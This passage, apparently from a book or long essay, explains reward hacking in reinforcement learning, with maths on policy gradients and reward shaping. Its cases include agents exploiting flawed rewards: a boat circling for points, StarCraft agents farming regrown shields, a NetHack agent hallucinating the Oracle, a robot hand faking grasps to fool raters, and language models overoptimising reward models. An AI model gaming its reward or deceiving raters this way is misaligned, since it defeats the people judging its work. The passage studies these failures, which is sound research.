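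| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

For comparison, random play averaged 210 in the real game, and the best entry on a public leaderboard averaged 820. At the two lowest temperatures, controllers with nearly perfect scores inside the model did slightly worse in the real game than random play.

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller didn't need a trick to survive. The model represented different possible events, such as a monster firing or holding still, as separate peaks in its range of predictions. With so little randomness, the program never switched to the peak where a fireball forms, so the monsters never shot, no matter what the player did. Almost any controller survived, so there was little basis for selecting one over another. The result at 0.50 probably has a similar cause.

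Higher temperatures brought the fireballs back. They also made exploits less reliable, because a trick that depends on one particular response from the model fails when the model samples a different one. Dodging fireballs works across many sampled responses, so its average score holds up better. Thompson's proposal to test each circuit on several chips relied on the same idea.

At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder to survive in than the game, and the controller scored higher in the game than in training. At 1.30, the model was so hard that the controller learned less, though it played more consistently. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later version of the work, says that agents that do well at higher temperatures generally do better in the normal game. In the table, this holds only up to 1.15.

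Someone who chose the temperature by the score inside the model would have picked 0.10, which gave the worst result of the five in the real game. Only tests in the real game showed that 1.15 was best. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber suggest repeatedly returning to the real environment, recording what the current controller does there, and retraining the model on the new data. This would correct the model in the situations the controller had learned to seek out. Reward models, which predict human ratings, can have the same kind of errors.

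### What the collected stories can show

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* presents 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. Its organisers asked for stories on the field's mailing lists and received 90 submissions. Dharna and colleagues present their 26 anecdotes as a sequel. Scientists recounted 16 of these first-hand for the paper, and the rest came from interviews, publications and other public accounts. The sequel concentrates on surprises that occurred while researchers were working on something else, and mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model will misbehave.

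These accounts are good evidence that the pattern recurs. Together with the hide-and-seek and Doom papers, they document it in evolutionary search and reinforcement learning, in hand-written and learned simulators, and over about thirty years. One faulty physics engine or one team's mistake can't explain all of it.

These cases still don't show how often exploits occur. The 90 submissions might represent a thousand projects or a hundred thousand, and the fraction published, 32 out of 90, measures only how selective the organisers were. The sample is also biased in both directions. The organisers asked for surprises and kept the best, which makes exploits look more common. But they also say that most such stories are never published, because researchers treat the exploits as bugs and fix them. Exploits that nobody noticed are missing too.

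Comparing conditions within a single project can at least show which ones matter. Baker and colleagues trained agents in seven versions of hide-and-seek that differed in the number of players, the boxes, the starting positions and the walls. In the three versions with walls, the agents went through all six stages, including box surfing, but in the others they stopped after two or four stages and never surfed.

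## The boat-racing agent that scored points without finishing

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Going in circles earned more points than racing under the game's ordinary scoring rules, whereas box surfing and the twitching swimmers depended on flaws in a simulator.

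### Three targets in a lagoon

People who play CoastRunners generally try to finish the race quickly, and ahead of the other boats if they can. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would go together with finishing the race, so it included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games.

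Using the score was also convenient because games already compute it, so a team can train agents on many games without writing a reward for each one. Dharna and colleagues note that using the score as the reward was standard practice for training agents on video games.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. According to OpenAI, it was also higher than any boat could earn by completing the course normally.

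That last comparison matters more, since the human players may have scored less only because they were trying to win the race. If no normal race could match the score from circling, longer training or better exploration would not have brought the agent back to the course. The flipped brick was probably a different failure, in which the search converged on a lower-scoring strategy.

Awarding points for hitting targets is a reasonable way to lead a boat around a course, as long as each target gives points only once. Dharna and colleagues point out that with a slightly different layout, or without the lagoon, the agent would probably not have learned to circle. So nobody could have found the fault by reading the reward function alone.

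### Deriving the policy gradient

OpenAI does not say which learning algorithm it used to train the boat-racing agent. Policy-gradient methods are a common choice for games like this, and their update rule takes only a few lines to derive.

At each time step *t*, the agent is in a situation *s*ₜ, takes an action *a*ₜ and receives a reward *r*ₜ. The *return* from that step is the sum of all the rewards from then on, with later ones counting for less:

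Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 all rewards count equally, while at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value.

The policy gives each action a probability, π(a | s), which depends on the weights of a neural network. Let *J* be the average return over all the games the policy might play. To raise *J*, the program needs the gradient ∇*J*, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises *J* fastest.

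Changing the weights changes the probability of each possible game but not its return. If a whole game has probability *P* and return *G*, then ∇J is the sum of G∇P over all possible games. Since ∇P equals P∇log P, this sum is also the average of G∇log P over games that the policy plays, so the program can estimate it by playing.

*P* is a product that includes the policy's probability for every action and the game's probability for every situation that follows. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the game's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the weights. Only the terms for the policy's actions remain, each multiplied by the return.

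Two changes make the estimate less noisy without altering its average. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the program counts only the return from that step onward. It can also subtract *V*(*s*), the average return that the policy gets from situation *s*, because this number is the same for every action available there. What is left is the *advantage*, the expected return after taking action *a* minus the average for the situation:

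A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return if the agent takes action *a* now and follows its policy afterwards. The policy gradient is then:

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

*E* stands for the average over games, and Σₜ adds up the steps of one game. When γ is below 1, the exact formula also multiplies each term by γᵗ, a factor that most programs leave out. The program makes each action more probable in proportion to how far its result exceeded the average, and less probable if its result fell short. The selection equation for evolving populations contains the same comparison with an average.

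The formula calculates the advantage from rewards alone, regardless of why an action earned them, so 120 points from a target in the lagoon count the same as 120 points from a target on the way to the finish. The game's own probabilities have dropped out too, so the program needs no description of the course. This is useful in practice because the same code can train a boat, a robot arm or a language model. It also means that a designer who wants the boat to race rather than circle has to make the reward distinguish between the two.

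### The effect of a time limit

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from CoastRunners. Suppose a course has 20 targets worth 120 points each and a bonus of 600 for finishing, so a complete race earns 3,000. A lagoon near the start has three targets, and a boat can circle it in 10 seconds, earning 360 points per lap. The game ends after 100 seconds, or earlier if the boat finishes, and future rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

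A boat that circles the whole time earns 3,600 points, 20% more than the 3,000 earned by one that finishes. If the policy chooses each strategy half the time, the average return is 3,300, so circling has an advantage of +300 and racing has an advantage of −300. The update makes racing less probable even though every finished race earned a bonus. As circling becomes more common, the average rises towards 3,600 and racing's advantage becomes more negative.

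An obvious repair is to raise the finishing bonus. How large it must be depends on the time limit:

| Time limit | Circling throughout | Racing with the 600-point bonus | Bonus needed for racing to pay more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 3,600 | 3,000 | over 1,200 |
| 200 seconds | 7,200 | 3,000 | over 4,800 |
| 400 seconds | 14,400 | 3,000 | over 12,000 |

A designer who tests the game at 100 seconds and sets the bonus to 1,500 will see the boat finish the race, because racing earns 3,900 points and circling earns 3,600. If someone later doubles the time limit, perhaps to give slow boats a chance, circling earns 7,200 points and racing still earns 3,900. Without discounting, no fixed bonus is large enough to make racing score higher at every time limit.

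Even a bonus large enough to make finishing score more than circling alone may not stop the circling, because the boat can circle first and then finish. Suppose the course takes 90 seconds, the time limit is 200 seconds, and the bonus is 5,000 points. A boat that races immediately scores 7,400. One that circles for 110 seconds before racing scores another 3,960, for a total of 11,360, so a well-trained agent would circle until it had just enough time left to finish.

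Discounting helps somewhat. If rewards lose 5% of their value for every 10 seconds of delay, then circling forever is worth 360 ÷ 0.05 = 7,200 points, so a large enough bonus will beat it whatever the time limit. But a bonus that arrives after 90 seconds is worth only 63% of its face value, so a longer course still needs a larger bonus. In this example, a designer who knew about the lagoon could much more simply reward each target only once, which would cut the lagoon's total to 360 points.

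### Rewards that cancel around a loop

*Reward shaping*, which means adding rewards for progress to speed up learning, had led an agent to go in circles long before CoastRunners. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes a 1998 paper by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting rewards on each lap.

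Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every situation a number, called its *potential* and written Φ(s). For a move from situation *s* to situation *s'*, the agent receives an extra reward of:

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The potential works like height on a hillside. The agent gains reward by moving up and loses it by moving down, so with γ = 1 the rewards along any route that returns to its starting point add up to zero. For the bicycle, the potential could be the negative of the distance to the goal.

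Klassen illustrates the difference with a short row of positions, where an agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so an agent with unlimited time scores more by going back and forth than by reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for every step away, the same two steps lose 2 points, as they did before any shaping.

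The proof that shaping of this kind leaves the best policy unchanged is mostly bookkeeping. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the extra rewards over a game of *N* steps. The potential of every situation along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels and the total is:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does. If the designer also sets the potential to zero wherever the game ends, shaping subtracts the same amount from every strategy's return, so the best strategy remains the best.

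The argument also works from any situation partway through a game. Shaping lowers both *Q*(*s*, *a*) and *V*(*s*) by Φ(*s*), so the advantage doesn't change, and a program that knew the exact advantages would make the same policy-gradient update with or without shaping. Real programs estimate advantages, often from a few steps of play, and a good potential helps them because a useful early move earns reward before the game is over.

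The condition that every ending must have a potential of zero is easy to miss. In an example from Grześ, one ending is worth 100 points and has a potential of 10, while another is worth nothing but has a potential of 1,000. For any γ above about 0.1, the shaped reward is higher for the worthless ending. When a time limit cuts a game short, the last situation also counts as an ending and needs a potential of zero, wherever the agent is.

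In the illustrative race, the designer could replace the points for targets with a potential equal to 120 times the number of target positions that the boat has passed on the course. Laps of the lagoon would then earn nothing. A boat that finished would gain up to 2,400 points on the way, lose them at the end and keep the bonus of 600. A boat that circled, or stopped halfway, would end with zero. Finishing would therefore earn more under any time limit long enough to allow it. With γ = 1, however, a slow finish would earn as much as a fast one, so a designer who wanted speed would have to add something like a penalty per second.

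### Where potential-based shaping doesn't help

Ng and his co-authors' theorem shows that adding a potential-based shaping reward doesn't change which strategy is best under the original reward. OpenAI's original reward was the game score, which was higher for circling than for racing, so adding a potential-based reward would still have favored circling. Shaping could have helped only if somebody had first replaced the score with a reward for finishing.

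Krakovna and colleagues treat the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. That description is fair if we treat finishing as the original reward and the points as an addition to it. In OpenAI's account, though, the score was already the reward, so the points were not an addition.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the reward can make a worse policy score best, except multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant or shifting it by a fixed amount. Other shaping can still work, as Popov's staged rewards for brick stacking eventually did.

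The theorem also leaves the designer to find a useful potential. Klassen notes that the ideal one is the return that the best policy would get from each situation, which would make learning easy. But a designer who already knew those returns would have little need to train an agent, so designers use rough estimates. For a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Jeon, Heim and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* that, on a humanoid robot, potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping, but were less sensitive to how large the designers made them.

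OpenAI suggested other ways to teach an agent that finishing the race matters. The agent could learn from recordings of human players, nearly all of whom try to finish, or from people who rate its attempts. It could also infer from many similar games that racing games are usually about finishing. Clark and Amodei warned that this last method could teach the wrong lesson. An agent used to games with little penalty for leaving the road might expect the same when the stakes are higher.

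### Regenerating shields and shallow dungeons

A StarCraft project had almost the same problem as the boat race. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) set up small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit in one of the armies. The goal was to win as many battles as possible, and running out of time counted as a defeat. The default reward gave points for damaging and killing enemy units, plus a bonus for winning.

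Units of the game's Protoss race have shields that regrow after a while without damage. In an account he wrote for Dharna and colleagues, Samvelyan recalls that agents with a chance to eliminate Protoss units instead let their shields recover, then damaged them again. Agents earned a reward each time they damaged a regrown shield, whereas they could get the bonus for winning only once.

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the rewards in these battles as 1 per point of damage, 10 per kill and 200 for a win. Samvelyan does not say whether the same values applied when the exploit appeared. If they did, 200 points of damage to regrown shields would have earned as much as the win bonus.

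The researchers later patched the exploit. One way to do so would be to subtract reward for every point of shield the enemy regenerates. With γ = 1, the damage reward would then be potential-based, because it would depend only on the enemy's remaining health and shield. *SMAClite* (2023), a lightweight imitation of the StarCraft battles, rewards agents for removing health and shields and includes a warning that regeneration can push the total reward above 20.

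The dungeon game NetHack is a less clear case. To win, or *ascend*, a player must go down through more than 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition that ranked programs by how often they ascended and then by their median game score. No program came close to ascending, so the median score decided the ranking.

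Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents learned to stay on the early levels and kill monsters repeatedly instead of going deeper. Hambro and colleagues are more cautious, saying they "sometimes" saw programs deliberately keep to the top levels. They link this to the ranking, which used median scores. The game rotated through strong and weak characters, so teams had to improve their results with the weak ones to raise their median. Staying near the surface protected those characters from dangerous monsters, but it probably also explains why so many of them starved.

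People wrote the top three programs by hand, so much of this behaviour was not learned in the usual sense. The winner, AutoAscend, stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level 8, according to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024). *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) reports that in some games AutoAscend spent a very large number of turns there and never went much deeper. For four months, its programmers could try changes, check the results on an automatic scoring system and revise, much as a training program does.

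Agents trained on the score do not always camp, either. In *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the software behind the competition, agents playing a monk reached dungeon level 5.4 on average, but the researchers called it "questionable" whether the game score would be enough to train an agent to win. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still uses the score for training but measures progress mainly by the deepest dungeon level and highest experience level an agent reaches, with the measure calibrated on human games.

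Camping also differs from circling in the lagoon because it earned far below the highest score available. Hambro and colleagues looked at 20,000 winning games by human players and found an average score of 6.98 million. AutoAscend's median was 5,300. Some experts do ascend with a deliberately low score, but a typical winner earns over a thousand times more than the best program in the competition did. The programs that stayed near the surface could not survive long enough to score that high.

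## Why a search may miss the highest-scoring strategy

The NetHack programs were too weak to earn the highest scores, but a search can also miss the best score on a task well within its abilities. This can happen when the first steps towards the best strategy score worse than the steps away from it. Researchers call such a score *deceptive*. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that ambitious objectives usually have this problem, because steadily improving the score does not lead to them.

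### Dead ends near the goal

Lehman and Stanley also ran the best-known test of the idea, in which simulated robots had a fixed time to get through a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, using six distance sensors and four more that gave the rough direction of the goal. An evolutionary search bred the networks. The ordinary score was higher for robots that finished closer to the goal.

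This score had no exploit, since only a robot that reached the goal could earn the maximum. But the harder of the two mazes had dead ends that stopped just short of the goal, while the real route passed through places further from it. Selection therefore removed robots that started along the real route and ran out of time, because they scored worse than robots stuck in a dead end.

The researchers then kept the same algorithm and settings but scored each robot on how far it finished from the nearest finishing points of other robots, past and present. This method is called *novelty search*. The program stopped when a robot reached the goal but gave no credit for getting close. As a control, a third version picked parents at random.

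| Basis for selection | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Random choice | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

In the harder maze, selecting for closeness to the goal was no better than selecting at random, while novelty search succeeded after about 35,000 trials on average. In the easier maze, novelty search took about 18,000 trials, compared with 56,000 when selecting for closeness. Finishing in a dead end is novel only the first few times. After that, robots that finish elsewhere leave more offspring, and eventually one of them reaches the goal.

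Novelty search worked partly because the maze was enclosed. When the researchers removed two of the outer walls, robots could always finish somewhere new in the empty space outside, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for selecting for closeness. The definition of novelty also mattered. When two robots counted as different only if they finished at different distances from the goal, novelty search solved the harder maze in 11 of 40 runs. The search therefore still relied on the designers' knowledge, because they decided that finishing position should vary.

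A search can also exploit a score that rewards novelty. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Peter Whidden, who trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it whenever the screen looked sufficiently different from every screen it had stored. The agent soon left the starting room, then stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new combinations of pixels. After Whidden raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be, the agent explored the map.

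### How slowly a policy gradient finds a rare strategy

The right route through the maze died out because it scored badly at first. A strategy can also lose out because the agent rarely tries it, even if it earns more each time.

Suppose that an agent chooses between two strategies, worth 0.9 and 0.6. A *softmax* policy, the usual kind, stores a number for each one, here *x* for the better strategy and *y* for the worse, and turns them into probabilities. The better strategy's probability is:

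p = eˣ/(eˣ + eʸ)

The average return is 0.9p + 0.6(1 − p), or 0.6 + 0.3p. Raising *x* slightly raises *p* at a rate of p(1 − p), so the gradient for *x* is 0.3p(1 − p), and the gradient for *y* is the same with a minus sign. Following both gradients widens the gap between *x* and *y* at a rate of 0.6p(1 − p). To find how fast the probability itself grows, we multiply by p(1 − p) once more:

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)² × 0.3

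The square slows the growth of a rare strategy. The agent seldom tries it, so *x* rises slowly, and while *p* is small, even a decent rise in *x* barely changes *p*. Only the first of these effects slows selection in an evolving population, so making an exploit ten times rarer delayed it by only about six generations in the selection example.

Solving the equation gives the time until the agent chooses the better strategy half the time, from a starting probability *p*:

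T = [1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p)] / 0.6

For small *p* the first term dominates, so a strategy that starts ten times rarer takes nearly ten times as long.

| Starting probability | Time to reach one half | Time with normalised rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 180 | 9.8 |
| 0.1% | 1,690 | 32 |
| 0.01% | 16,700 | 100 |

The unit of time depends on the size of the updates. With a learning rate of 0.01, one unit is 100 updates, so a run that starts at 0.1% goes through about 169,000 updates in which little seems to happen.

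These figures assume exact gradients, but real programs have to estimate them. If a program uses 100 attempts per update, a strategy tried 1% of the time will appear in about 63% of its batches, and one tried 0.1% of the time in fewer than 10%. In the other batches every attempt scores the same, so the update has no basis for favoring one strategy over another.

A strategy that the agent never tries gets no reinforcement, however much it would have scored. A softmax policy never sets a probability to exactly zero, but a long strategy can still be so unlikely that the agent never tries it in practice. If success takes 20 particular actions in a row and the policy gives each a 10% chance, the whole sequence comes up on average once in 10²⁰ attempts.

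The last column of the table shows the effect of normalising rewards, a common step in which the program subtracts the batch average and divides by the standard deviation. In a batch of 100 with one score of 0.9 and 99 of 0.6, the one success beats the average by 0.297. The standard deviation is only 0.030, so after normalising, the advantage is about 10. Some of the speed-up comes from taking a bigger step, which a higher learning rate would also give. The more important change is that a strategy ten times rarer, whether it is an exploit or an honest solution, now takes only about three times as long to learn. The column assumes very large batches, since normalising can't help with a strategy that never appears in one.

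### Two starting points in Minecraft

Developers can shorten these waits by starting from a policy that already tries useful things. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), researchers at OpenAI trained a network to imitate people in about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, which usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes. The agent earned reward for each item on the way, from logs and planks to iron and diamonds.

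From a random start, the agent received almost no reward and never learned to gather logs reliably. Starting from the imitation network, it reached an average reward of about 13. It did best when it started from a version of that network trained further on videos of the first few minutes of play, averaging a reward of 25 and making an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%.

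The researchers also penalised the agent for moving too far from the policy it started with. Without the penalty, the agent learned to make only the four items that the starting policy could already make, probably because it lost the skills needed for later items before those skills had earned any reward.

Dharna and colleagues describe an exploit involving Minecraft's recipe book. If a player clicks on an item in the book and closes the inventory before the game fills in the crafting grid, the item shows up in the inventory although the player has not made it and can't use it. The reward program counted it anyway. The agent that started from the general imitation network learned this trick and collected the reward for a crafting table without having one, which left it unable to make the tools that come next. The agent with extra early-game training did not get stuck this way.

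A phantom crafting table earns 1 point, the same as a real one, but only a real one lets the agent go on to everything else on the list. On this account, the search settled on an exploit that scored far below the intended strategy because the intended strategy was too rare at the start. An agent that already makes tools fairly often would lose the points for those tools by faking the table.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile. According to *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, the agent that started from the general network got as far as mining iron ore and crafting furnaces, which takes real tools. It then failed to smelt the ore, probably because the starting network was so unlikely to do so even with the right materials. The researchers who spoke to Dharna and colleagues attributed the agent's failure mainly to phantom crafting. My guess is that the furnace was a phantom, which would fit both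 accounts because it would earn its reward but smelt nothing. Either way, the outcomes from the two starting points were very different even though the reward was the same.

Some of the intended rewards were misleading too. The quickest way to get cobblestone is to make a wooden pickaxe and dig straight down, leaving the crafting table on the surface. But the next item, a stone pickaxe, requires both cobblestone and a table, so an agent that gets very good at collecting cobblestone makes the stone pickaxe harder to craft.

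### Hallucinating the Oracle

In NetHack, a stronger search found an exploit that weaker ones had missed. One task in the standard research version of the game gives an agent 50 points for reaching the Oracle, a character who lives at least five levels down. Agents trained on this reward alone made no meaningful progress, and neither did agents given standard bonuses for novelty.

In *Motif* (2023), Klissarov and colleagues used a language model, Llama 2, to create an extra reward for a program learning to play NetHack. Llama 2 read pairs of the short messages that the game displays, such as a note that a door has opened, and picked the one that suggested better progress. A smaller network learned to predict these choices, and its output became the extra reward. The reward for a message was reduced each time it reappeared in a game.

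With both rewards, the agent completed the Oracle task in about 30% of games, or 40% according to the later account by Dharna and colleagues. It almost always stayed on the first level, surviving for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse. Eating the corpse causes hallucinations, which make monsters look like other characters. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking it, and if the agent lived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle. The program that checked for success used only the character's appearance, so it awarded the 50 points.

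*Motif* calls this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each produced acceptable behaviour alone produced an exploit when combined. That description seems to understate the problem with the task reward, whose check was faulty from the beginning. Agents trained on the task reward alone behaved acceptably only because they made no progress. Adding the language model's reward kept the agent alive long enough to exploit the fault.

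When the researchers reworded the language model's instructions without really changing their meaning, the resulting agent went down into the dungeon and looked for the Oracle as intended. Both strategies earned the same 50 points, so the task reward can't explain why the two agents learned different ones. The new wording slightly changed which messages earned the extra reward, and this changed what the agent tried during training. The researchers also closed the loophole by counting success only when the agent was not hallucinating. The agent still learned the task, though it succeeded less often.

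### More capable agents

If stronger searches find more exploits, a reward that seems safe with one agent may fail with a stronger one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this on four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote a "true" reward for each task and nine faulty proxies across the four tasks, trained agents of different sizes on the proxies, and measured how they did on the true rewards.

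In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as agents became more capable, and in four of those it fell abruptly. The clearest example involves cars joining a motorway, where the true reward favoured short journeys but the proxy measured average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars into the traffic, which slowed everyone a little, while larger ones kept their cars stopped on the slip road.

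In a hypothetical example, 19 cars on the motorway and one joining car all travel at 25 metres per second, so their average speed is 25. If the joining car stops and the others speed up to 30, the average rises to 28.5, even though the joining car never reaches its destination.

Checking beforehand that the proxy agreed with the true reward would have given little warning, because the two were positively correlated across test runs in most of the cases where the true reward fell. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent, but each detector did little better than chance on at least one task.

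The other four proxies caused no such harm as the networks grew. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they scored more points in the ordinary way, although some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, since the networks were tiny by current standards. In the motorway example, the trusted agent had a single layer of four units. Later work supports part of the finding. In *Motif*, agents found the Oracle much more consistently when the reward came from the largest of three language models, with 70 billion parameters, than when it came from the two smaller ones. The larger model improved the reward rather than the agent's own network, but this still made the search more effective.

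In Minecraft, by contrast, the better-prepared agent avoided the exploit. The difference is probably due to which strategy scored higher. Parking the car scored higher on the proxy than merging, whereas a phantom crafting table scored far less than a real one followed by real tools. A better search therefore led to the exploit in the first case and away from it in the second. Before relying on a more capable agent to avoid an exploit, a designer would need to know whether the exploit scores higher than the intended strategy.

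### Whether the agent comes to want reward

In policy-gradient training, reward is a number that sets the size and direction of an update to the network. The update strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and that computation need not have anything to do with reward. AI safety researcher Alex Turner made this point in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which disputed the common description of trained agents as trying to get reward.

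Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. While the robot earns these rewards, its network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so training strengthens the parts that deal with those. If the robot later works out that the button controls its training, it could seize the button, but training has never reinforced pressing the button or thinking about it. A robot that cares about tidying might avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to care about something else.

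This argument applies the earlier point about untried strategies to what goes on inside the network. It is compatible with agents learning exploits. The boat learned to circle the lagoon because doing so had earned points, and it could learn this without having any notion of points. Agents may still come to pursue reward, since the argument shows only that training on reward doesn't guarantee it.

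Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a policy that understands the world well could choose the actions it expects to be rewarded. Whenever the most rewarded action differs from the one that best does the task, such a policy will outscore one that sincerely tries to do the task, so training should favour it over time. In the two-strategy example, Christiano's reply is about which strategy is worth 0.9, while Turner's argument is about whether that strategy's starting probability is high enough to matter.

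Neither can be settled in general, because the probability that a system tries a reward-seeking strategy at the start of training depends on the system. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent fits Turner's picture, since it kept following the wrong bot even though it could observe the penalties. A language model is a harder case because it has already been trained on a great deal of text about tests, graders and how people cheat on them, so the probability may start well above zero.

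Turner's argument also applies less well to programs that plan. DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and Atari games, uses a learned model to look ahead and choose moves that lead to high predicted reward or a high chance of winning. Predicted reward is an explicit target for such a program because the designers wrote the search for it into the code.

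## Systems trained on human approval and on models that predict it

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects without writing a reward function. People watched pairs of short videos and picked the one that looked closer to a grasp. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes this behavior and how the team fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. Dharna and colleagues add that the raters saw the hand from only one angle.

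As with the flipped brick, some early movements probably lined the gripper up with the object on the screen by accident, and raters preferred them.

The researchers had good reason to use ratings, because people can often recognise what they want without being able to define it. In the same project, a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. The reward function that the team spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip.

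### How a reward model learns from comparisons

While the person made those 900 comparisons, the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, far more than anyone could have watched in that time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore trained a reward model, a neural network that learns to predict human ratings, and used its predictions as the agent's score.

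A rater sees two clips of one or two seconds each and picks the better one. The network gives every step of a clip a reward and adds the rewards up. If the totals for the two clips are *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first is:

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Equal totals give each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring clip a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made more probable. The program also allows for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the choice is. The agent learns from the predicted rewards by a policy-gradient method while the program keeps sending new clips to the raters. Agents trained with 700 comparisons from people did nearly as well on a set of simulated robotics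 tasks as agents trained on the real reward.

The comparisons cover only behaviour that appears in the clips. The network has to extrapolate to any other behaviour, and the fitting doesn't correct bad extrapolations. This matters little at first, because the agent still behaves much as it did in the clips. But each update moves the agent towards behaviour with higher predicted reward, including behaviour whose reward the network overestimates. The neural network that simulated the game Doom had the same weakness in situations that random play seldom reached.

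Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. On the table-tennis game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. Raters who keep working throughout training can see such behaviour and mark it down.

### Stories that ended in a wedding

Language models trained against a reward model can learn equally odd behavior. According to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an essay on repetitive output from language models, Paul Christiano recalled that OpenAI once accidentally overtrained an early GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever story it continued, the model ended up describing a wedding party. The transition was usually plausible, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story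 about a wedding.

A likely explanation is that the reward model was more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding earned the most reward however the story began. The anecdote is second-hand, though, and Christiano knew of no further investigation. The team had tried the model only on prompts from fiction. OpenAI has also described training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue text with positive sentiment, using people's choices among four samples. Neither account establishes that this was the same model.

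The same essay reproduces a better-documented example from OpenAI's work on summarising. A model trained too long against a reward model wrote nearly all its summaries to one template, with misspellings and a closing "pls halp". Repetitive output may sometimes have another cause. The essay originally attributed the repetitive output of the model in its main example to reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to a correction at the top, OpenAI had probably trained that model by a different method, though apparently on the same human feedback data.

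### Measuring how much optimisation is too much

Finding the point where further training does harm would require new human ratings at every stage, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treating its score as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to written instructions, marking the response it scored higher as the preferred one. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the language model's responses were improving.

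They optimised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* responses to a prompt and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the language model. In reinforcement learning, a policy-gradient method updates the language model's weights.

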